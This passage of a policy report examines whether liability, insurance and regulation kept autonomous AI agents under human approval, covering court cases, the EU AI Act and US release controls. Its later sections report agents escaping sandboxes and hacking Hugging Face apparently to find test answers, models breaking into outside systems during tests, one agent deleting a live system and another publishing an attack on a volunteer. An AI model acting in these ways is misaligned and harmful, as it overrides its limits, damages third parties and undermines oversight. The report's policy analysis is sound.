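Both interpretations also leave out the companies. When a user switches to auto mode, a classifier decides which actions to allow, and Anthropic writes its default rules. Users can change many of those rules, but most probably won't. Anthropic's first account of auto mode listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch as a blocked action, but the later documentation lists it as allowed by default. If a business publishes its main branch automatically, that change could determine whether a person sees new code before it reaches customers.

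## Whether liability made companies hold agents back

Up to December 2026, fear of paying for an agent's mistakes did little to keep agents off the market. Companies that sell agents used contracts to pass much of the risk to customers. Except in cases involving cars, no court appears to have ordered anyone to pay damages for something an AI agent did by itself. Liability may still have influenced which actions agents need approval for, but there is little evidence because the most relevant lawsuits are unfinished.

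Most of the prominent lawsuits over harm from AI are about what chatbots said. Tech Policy Press reported that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI could lose a great deal of money, but when a chatbot only talks, a person still has to act on what it says. The cases are therefore weak evidence of whether owners will let AI systems act alone.

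### Who has to pay

Suppose the online shop's coding agent makes the double-charging bug worse, and the shop takes an extra $40 from each of 1,000 customers. The agent can't repay them, because an AI system is not a legal person and owns nothing. The shop, as deployer, the agent's developer, or both may have to pay. A consumer who uses an agent directly may also have to pay.

In law, as in economics, an "agent" acts for a principal. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, used this relationship to analyze who might be liable under US law, and for what, when an AI system takes the agent's place. Agency law and ordinary contract law together give an injured person four main ways to bring a claim.

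| Route | Who usually pays | What the injured person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever broke the agreement, often the deployer | That there was an agreement and the other side broke it |
| Negligence | The deployer or the developer | That a lack of reasonable care caused the harm |
| Vicarious liability, from agency law | The deployer, as principal | That the agent did wrong while working for the principal |
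| Product liability | The developer, or another company in the supply chain | That a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm |

The shop's customers would use the first route. They agreed to pay once, so the shop owes them $40,000 however careful it was.

Negligence is the best support for the liability objection. A principal can be negligent in supervising an agent or in selecting one, for example by choosing one unsuited to the job. A claim of negligent supervision would be easier to argue against a shop that had turned off every permission prompt. But the supervision the law requires depends on the circumstances, and a court might accept a sandbox and automatic tests as reasonable care.

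Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Courts have not settled whether they will extend this to AI agents. If they do, a deployer couldn't escape liability by showing that somebody had approved the agent's action, so approval would be worth having only if it prevented mistakes.

Agency law also covers the deals an agent makes. Most US states have adopted a model law from 1999 under which software can form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed it. A shopper whose agent orders the wrong sofa may therefore have to pay for it.

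Writers on driverless cars worried most about product liability, which fits AI agents less well than cars. Software has features of both a product and a service, and Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they gain autonomy. US courts also rarely allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, the kind a faulty coding or shopping agent is most likely to cause.

Scholars disagree about who should pay for accidents involving agents. One argument for strict liability on developers is that they can prevent accidents at the lowest cost, since users can neither inspect an agent properly nor change how it works. Developers can reply that they cannot know what customers will use it for. A developer that expected to pay would sell a more restricted agent, while a deployer that expected to pay would keep requiring its approval for the actions of whatever agent it bought.

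It also matters whether companies can predict what they would owe. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that existing law needs to be adjusted, not replaced. Herbosch points out that courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. This responds to the many scholars who think AI systems are too unpredictable for courts to say what caused a given harm. If Herbosch is right, a company's lawyers can already make a reasonable guess at what it would owe. They can be fairly confident about the shop's refunds, but much less confident about what the developer owes the shop.

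### How developers pass the risk to customers

The developer's contract with the shop probably limits what the shop can recover. OpenAI's US terms of use, for example, have capped its liability to a user at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A subscriber who pays $200 a month and loses $50,000 through an agent's mistake could recover at most $2,400 under that clause. Auto-GPT's developers went further by asking users to compensate them for any claims. A small shop usually has to accept the standard terms, although a large company can negotiate better ones.

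These clauses bind only the people who agreed to them. The shop's customers never accepted the developer's terms and could try to sue the developer, but they are more likely to make a claim against the shop, which took their money. If the shop pays them and then seeks the money from the developer, the cap limits how much it can recover.

Gabison and Xian see good reason to divide the risk by contract, because developers dislike a risk they cannot measure. They add that legislators and courts first have to settle who is liable when there is no contract, because until then neither side knows what it is giving up by signing one.

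Caps like this give developers less reason to hold agents back and deployers more, but the risk can deter only deployers who know about it. A bank's lawyers will read the terms before the bank buys an agent, but a programmer who turns off permission prompts to save time has probably never read them.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its AI system involved a very small sum. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and Air Canada's chatbot wrongly suggested that passengers could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, essentially the difference between the two fares, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate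 a BC man*.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

This case was also about what a chatbot said. The reasoning would extend fairly easily to an airline's AI agent that booked the wrong ticket, though a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. An award of a few hundred dollars is unlikely to worry an airline, but it might if thousands of passengers made the same claim.

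### Workday's screening software

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later, which suggests that no person had read it.

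Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was not covered by the laws against discrimination in hiring. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order of the U.S. District Court, N.D. California. She reasoned that those laws apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. Lin saw no legal difference between delegating that job to software and to a person. The order allowed the case to continue but did not find that Workday had discriminated, and it dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

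Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers would have to know about the screening before anyone could sue them for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt as well, nobody would be liable. Handing a decision to software could then reduce total liability, and with it the deterrent that the liability objection relies on.

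More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argued that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications to any employer end that way, and the features could still make those outcomes more common for some groups.

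The plaintiffs say that Workday used the same screening system for all its customers, so one trial could settle whether it discriminates, according to the law firm Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) explains. But few people would pay for a lawsuit over a single rejected application. Experts suggest there have been few such cases partly because applicants don't know when employers are using AI, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective*.

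Workday has paid no damages so far, but the case shows how liability might encourage a vendor to leave the final click to the customer's staff, whether or not they read the application first. Workday's best defence is that people at each employer made the decisions. In a statement to The Spokesman-Review for *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, it said that its tools have "human oversight at their core".

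There is little sign that the lawsuit frightened customers away. During the case, Johns Hopkins, Maryland's largest private employer, was preparing to move much of its hiring to Workday. But customers can leave the AI features turned off, so the move doesn't prove that Hopkins was willing to risk using them.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Of the three cases, Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity comes closest to involving an AI agent as this report defines the term. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant, which can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and did not have the Assistant identify itself to websites as an AI agent, a step that would have let Amazon block it.

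Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a federal law against computer hacking and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then overturned it on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* described this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

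The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously under Perplexity's direction, so its actions are Perplexity's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. "Tool" here means an instrument, not a system that only gives advice. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

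Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* takes the ruling to suggest that a developer is not automatically responsible for what its agent does, even if it guides the agent through the task. If courts took the same view of other kinds of harm, more of the risk would fall on users. But the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including claims for injury or loss, and noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

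Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider and lost on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It then filed an amended complaint based on contract law, and blocked Meta's new shopping agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed", so Amazon, too, was relying on a contract with the user. By 1 December a judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

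No one has won damages, but neither Perplexity nor Meta behaved as the strong form of the liability objection predicts. Perplexity ignored warnings from Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, though it is a start-up and Sotala expected start-ups to take such risks. Meta has far more to lose, and about a month after the appeals ruling it released an agent that shopped on Amazon. The threat was mild, however, because Amazon mainly wanted the agents to stay away and the judges found its evidence of harm weak. A company might be much more careful about an agent that could empty a customer's bank account.

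### The break-ins during tests

The break-ins of 2026 are a clearer test of whether anyone is held liable when an agent does something plainly wrong. Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

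Two of the usual obstacles to a claim were missing. The victims had not signed away their rights in a contract with the developer, and the developer had no customer to blame.

Even so, no lawsuit, compensation payment or criminal charge over these break-ins appears to have become public by early December 2026. One likely reason is that the hacking law Amazon relied on covers only intentional access, and a company that thinks it is running a simulation doesn't intend to enter anyone's system. A private claim under that law also requires a loss of at least $5,000. Negligence fits the facts better, since misconfiguring a test is ordinary carelessness, but the victim would still have to prove damage. Some victims may have settled privately, and others may still sue, since the hacking law allows two years for a private claim.

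Anthropic did not act as if it greatly feared lawsuits. It published an account that a victim's lawyers could use, and in October, weeks after the last disclosure, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps. Security tests and customers' working sessions carry different risks, so Anthropic could reasonably tighten controls on one and loosen them on the other. But if the break-ins had cost it a large sum, it would probably have thought harder about changing the default.

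### Changes in the law

Marchant and Lindor noted that US legislators had shielded several useful industries from lawsuits, and AI might have received the same protection. But up to late 2026, the main new laws on AI liability mostly made it easier to sue.

California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. Connecticut's SB 5 contains a narrower rule, which has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

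These laws bar companies from arguing that "the AI did it", a defence that had already failed for Air Canada. If that defence worked, companies would have a legal reason to take people out of decisions. Preventing that may be the laws' main effect on autonomy.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, so the injured person would not have had to trace the connection through the software. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and planned to withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year.

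The EU's new Product Liability Directive survived, and will cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The developer also can't use its terms to escape liability to the injured person, so the protection described above won't apply to harms the directive covers.

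The directive lets individuals claim only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, and businesses can't claim at all. It would cover a family whose photographs an agent wiped, but not the shop's customers if an agent charged them twice, because they lost only money. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include some of the least restricted agents.

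The directive therefore puts little pressure on the makers of coding agents, and more on companies whose agents control physical devices or consumers' files. If liability restrains developers, these companies' agents should become more cautious in Europe than in the United States from 2027. That difference would be better evidence than any available so far, unless Europe's other AI rules caused it.

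### Insurance

Insurance is a direct test of whether companies loosen their limits on an agent when someone else carries the risk, but the market for insuring agents is still new.

Some insurers have been moving to limit their cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI. A shop whose policy contains such a clause would have to pay for an agent's mistakes itself, and may not find out until it makes a claim.

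Other insurers see a business opportunity in covering AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a safety standard it developed.

Both trends suggest that professionals who price risk take agents' mistakes seriously. Neither shows that companies restrict uninsured agents more tightly, and there seems to be no published comparison of insured and uninsured companies' approval settings. Such a comparison could also be hard to interpret, because an insurer might require human approval as a condition of cover. Insured companies would then require more human approval, and liability would still be the cause.

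### When a human review is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when liability alone would justify paying a reviewer. All the numbers below are invented, except for one detection rate. For each task an agent performs,

expected liability = p × λ × D

where p is the chance that the agent causes harm, D is the size of the damage and λ is the share of the damage that the company actually ends up paying. The share is usually below one, because many victims never sue, some lose, and contracts or insurance shift part of the bill.

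Now suppose that a human reviewer catches a share q of the harmful actions, and that each review costs c. The review pays for itself only if

q × p × λ × D > c

| | Coding task | Medical task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, p | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share paid, λ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Damage, D | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected liability | $0.20 | $50 |
| Cost of a review, c | $1 | $20 |
| Saving if the reviewer catches half | $0.10 | $25 |
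| Saving if the reviewer catches 13.6% | $0.03 | $6.80 |

The company drops the coding review, because even a perfect reviewer would save it only 20 cents. The medical reviewer has to catch at least 40% of the harmful actions to be worth $20. The company therefore keeps the medical review if the reviewer catches half of them, but not if the reviewer catches 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the paid testers refused in Anthropic's experiment.

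This fits the weak form of the liability objection. It also explains how a company can take liability seriously and still let a coding agent work unsupervised.

The calculation also suggests that the restraint will weaken as agents improve. If the medical agent became ten times more reliable, the expected liability would fall to $5 a task. Even a perfect reviewer would then not be worth $20 a task, so the company would drop the review although the law had not changed. But owners may trust a more reliable agent with more valuable work, which would raise D again.

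The share of the damage a company pays, λ, matters as much as the damage itself. If the people accusing Workday of discrimination have to sue one at a time and most of them give up, λ falls, although the alleged discrimination is the same. Laws like AB 316 raise λ, as do exclusion clauses in insurance policies.

The formula leaves out the company's own losses. The shop would lose customers as well as the refunds, and losing them might alone justify a $1 review. The formula also treats mistakes as separate events, but an agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts before anyone notices. A large company could survive the resulting claims, but a start-up might go bankrupt and leave most of them unpaid, so its λ is lowest for the most damaging mistakes.

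Finally, the formula assumes that a reviewer is useful only for catching mistakes. A reviewer can also help the company in court, because a company that had a person check each action looks more careful than one that didn't. If the review changes the share paid from λ₀ to λ₁, it saves

p × D × (λ₀ − (1 − q) × λ₁)

Suppose that having a reviewer halves the medical company's share, from 0.5 to 0.25. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the harmful actions would then save the company $28.40 a task, more than the $20 the reviewer costs. Even one who catches nothing would save it $25. The company would keep a person in the loop because of liability, as the objection predicts, but nobody would have much control over the agent.

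## Whether regulators limited what agents may do alone

By December 2026, hardly any law required a person to approve what an AI agent did. The European Union had adopted a broad requirement for human oversight but postponed it until December 2027. The US government had intervened forcefully in which models companies could release, rather than in what agents could do alone. The best evidence that regulation limited agents came from Britain, where Meta launched its agent without access to customers' bank accounts.

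A rule tests the objection directly only if it requires a person to oversee an AI system or make the final decision. Rules about which models may be sold can keep a dangerous model off the market, but they leave customers free to let permitted models act alone. Governments have also published guidance on when a person should approve an agent's actions, but companies can ignore it.

### Europe's oversight duty

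The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the person doing so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
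- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in, would often be enough. It goes further only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the EU or a national government can exempt the police and border authorities.

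High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. They also include systems for sensitive uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring people's credit. An agent built only to fix the shop's double-charging bug would not normally count as high-risk.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) found a gap in how the EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight. The developer has to make oversight possible and tell the deployer which measures to take, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to take them. The deployer does have to assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks appear. A company could perhaps comply by giving one well-trained employee a stop button for hundreds of agents.

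Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that a stop button suits agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and there may be no safe state to return to after an agent has taken an irreversible action. If a person presses the button, they have to understand what the agent is doing soon enough to stop it. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though the agent waited for them to answer. Someone watching hundreds of agents that don't wait would probably catch fewer dangerous commands.

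### Whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is hard to define for a product that can do almost any office task.

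The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classified an agent as high-risk if its developer presented it as useful for nearly everything and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service was not enough if the advertising promoted those uses. For example, a company could not avoid the classification by forbidding customers to screen job applicants with its agent if its promotional video showed the agent doing so.

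The draft would also make the duty harder to avoid. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, several agents working together towards a high-risk purpose would count as one system, and adding a human reviewer would not make a system less high-risk. A business that builds its own agent to sift CVs can take on the developer's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

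The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. If the Commission's reading stands, the makers of general-purpose agents will have a strong reason to rule out high-risk uses throughout their contracts and advertising. That would limit which jobs their agents do in Europe, but the agents could still do the rest without approval.

### The postponement

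The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed sensitive uses and a year later for regulated products. On 27 July 2026, an amending regulation came into force that postponed both dates, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The technical standards that would show developers how to comply were also late. In May, Data Protection Report counted three that had reached public consultation, with most still in preparation. Legislators may therefore have postponed the duties because companies weren't ready, without changing their minds about human oversight.

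Even so, if the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, which they may not, agents would be able to complete software tasks more than 20 times as long after the 16 months it took for the first duties to begin.

Parts of the Act already apply to agents. Since August 2026, transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people, and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks. A model's autonomy and tool use can help place it in that group, so autonomy can bring extra duties. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. It lists loss of control among four risks that developers must always assess. But Gardhouse and colleagues found that it includes little about how to control an agent and does not discuss emergency stops.

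### Decisions made entirely by machine

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes closer to requiring a human decision. Since 2018, its Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

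Courts have not let companies avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by putting a person at the end of the process. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA was making an automated decision when it calculated a credit score that a lender relied on heavily. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had made automated decisions when it deactivated some drivers' accounts, because its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber's software was not an AI agent as the term is now used, but a business whose employees approve an agent's decisions without reading them could face the same argument.

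The two laws cover only some of what agents do:

| What the agent does without approval | Oversight duty in the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a shop's payment code | None, unless the product counts as high-risk | Does not apply |
| Buys a sofa for its user | None, unless the product counts as high-risk | Unlikely to apply |
| Rejects a job applicant | From 2 December 2027 | Applies now, with exceptions |
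| Refuses someone a loan on the basis of a credit score | From 2 December 2027 | Applies now, with exceptions |
| Controls a safety component of a surgical robot | From 2 August 2028 | Unlikely to apply |

The table's first two rows cover coding and shopping, the uses for which companies have most visibly sold autonomous agents. European law mostly protects people from decisions that someone else's machine makes about them, and does much less to stop them from handing their own work or shopping to a machine. That is how people would begin to give up control willingly.

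Other governments have similar rules. Since 2021, China's personal information law has let people refuse decisions that greatly affect them if a machine alone made them. From January 2027, Californian privacy regulations will generally require businesses to let people opt out of significant automated decisions or appeal to a person. Decisions with a human reviewer are exempt only if the reviewer can interpret the software's output, considers it and has the authority to change the result. Britain, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that lets organisations automate more of these decisions, as long as people can still challenge them and ask for human intervention.

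### American control over releases

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, then design a framework for developers to submit unreleased models voluntarily. The order expressly did not create compulsory licensing, and Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have done so unless a statute authorized it.

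Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) described a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

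An October article in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had said much the same in June, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the case from the left. Developers now know that the government may force them to withdraw a model they release without permission, so asking is not really voluntary. The argument is persuasive, although a proper licensing system would also include published requirements for approval. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it.

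Some of the government's motives may have had little to do with safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were continuing a feud with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. If that is right, the withdrawal is poor evidence that safety norms restrain AI companies.

As far as the public record shows, these measures addressed capability, not autonomy. A model that is very good at finding security flaws would worry the government even if a person had to type every command it suggested. The published order does not require a person to supervise the models that pass. Six weeks after its models returned, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users, and no US agency is known to have objected. Testing for hacking ability could still make unsupervised agents less dangerous, and the unpublished framework may contain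 conditions on autonomy.

California's SB 53 and AB 316 don't require a person to approve an agent's actions. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy in court. The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the law firm Jenner & Block expected California and Colorado to be the main targets.

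### Meta's Muse in Britain

Meta's shopping agent, Muse, launched in the United States in September 2026 and had been downloaded more than 10 million times when it reached Britain in late November. The American version can read users' bank balances, investments and mortgage details to give personalised financial guidance, but the British version can't. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that Meta wants to connect Muse to British banking services, but only after speaking to regulators and getting any necessary licences.

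This is good evidence for the weak form of the regulatory objection. Meta was selling Muse, a popular agent, in two countries and gave it less access in one, apparently because of financial regulation. But the restriction covers what Muse can access and which services it can offer, and similar licensing rules apply to human financial advisers. Meta could remove the restriction by getting a licence, without adding any human approval of Muse's actions.

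Meta says that Muse does need the user's agreement to make a purchase or send an email, and that a second "security agent" checks its actions against the user's permissions, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*. British regulators are not known to have demanded either safeguard. Customers' caution would explain the approval step just as well as a regulator's demand. In a survey the regulators cited, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

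The regulators had some influence over the launch but didn't control it. Meta changed its consumer terms after talks with the competition authority and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. It declined the financial regulator's request to test Muse jointly before the launch, according to Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*. Such tests usually need weeks or months of preparation, and Meta had told the regulator about its plans only the month before.

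British regulators will have another chance to intervene if Meta loosens the approval step. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that an update that reduces human oversight can change how the law applies to an agent. In November, the regulators told companies to check each such change against the rules.

### Guidance and declarations

Singapore launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Its digital ministry called the framework the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework recommends that businesses choose important points at which a person must approve the agent's next action. Compliance is voluntary, but businesses remain legally accountable for their agents' actions (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New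 Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

The Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards for financial regulation, gave banks similar advice in October. It said they should decide in advance which conditions require human approval, and supervise agents more closely when they are more autonomous or their tasks are riskier. The Board dropped an earlier suggestion that banks treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). It warned instead that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

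Neither body recommended that people approve everything an agent does, although both could have done so without consequence to themselves because their advice is not binding. They evidently accept that agents will do routine work alone. This is evidence against the strong form of the regulatory objection, even when it is taken only as a claim about what regulators want.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to seek this agreement when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The speech was mainly about AI systems that improve themselves, so a government can support the principle and still welcome an agent that books holidays without approval.

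China has acted more directly against one agent. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that the authorities had warned state-owned companies and government agencies against installing OpenClaw on office computers because of security risks. The warning restricts where people may use the agent, but it would apply even if a person approved every action. China's draft export controls of October 2026 also mention agents but concern the transfer of technology abroad.

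### Enforcement

No regulator appears to have punished anyone simply for letting an AI agent act without approval. The closest case is a lawsuit California brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. It concerns an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during one of OpenAI's security tests in July.

An agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers to a test. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions over five days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents.

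The complaint also alleges that another agent escaped during training on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, having people on the loop did not help much, because nothing stopped the agent until they responded.

California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, claims that no court has yet tested. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

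The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, but an injunction would probably matter more because it could force OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors its agents.

The California case is about agents that escaped from tests, whereas the 2010s predictions were about owners who deliberately let their systems act alone. A company could satisfy California by building better sandboxes and still sell an agent that never asks for permission. The European Commission's recent inquiries also focus on safety incidents. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

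### Whether regulators are just slow

Regulation often follows visible harm, so a few years with little regulation do not refute Pinker's expectation that society would learn to make AI safe. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress did not order national safety standards for cars until 1966, 58 years after Ford introduced the Model T.

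No office or shopping agent acting alone has caused harm comparable to the 1937 poisonings. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an Amazon coding agent that deleted a live system, causing a 13-hour outage, and an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Both incidents are alarming, but legislators have changed the law over much worse ones. California sued OpenAI four months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which is quick for a government.

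AI regulation will probably resemble earlier regulation of drugs or cars. Regulators made drug companies prove safety before selling anything, and the closest equivalent for AI is testing models before release. They made car makers fit seat belts and build stronger vehicles, while people kept buying cars in huge numbers. If regulators treat agents like cars, they will require better sandboxes, logs and emergency stops, which could make owners more willing to let agents work unsupervised.

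The postponement of the AI Act is harder to explain as ordinary slowness. The EU didn't need a disaster to prompt it, because it had already written its oversight duty and set a date for it. It then gave companies more time just as agents were spreading. The Council of the EU approved the delay on 29 June, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so legislators could not have taken the attack into account. But they have not brought the dates forward since, and companies can use the extra 16 months to build their businesses around agents that work alone. By December 2027, having a person oversee those agents may require companies to refill jobs they have already cut.

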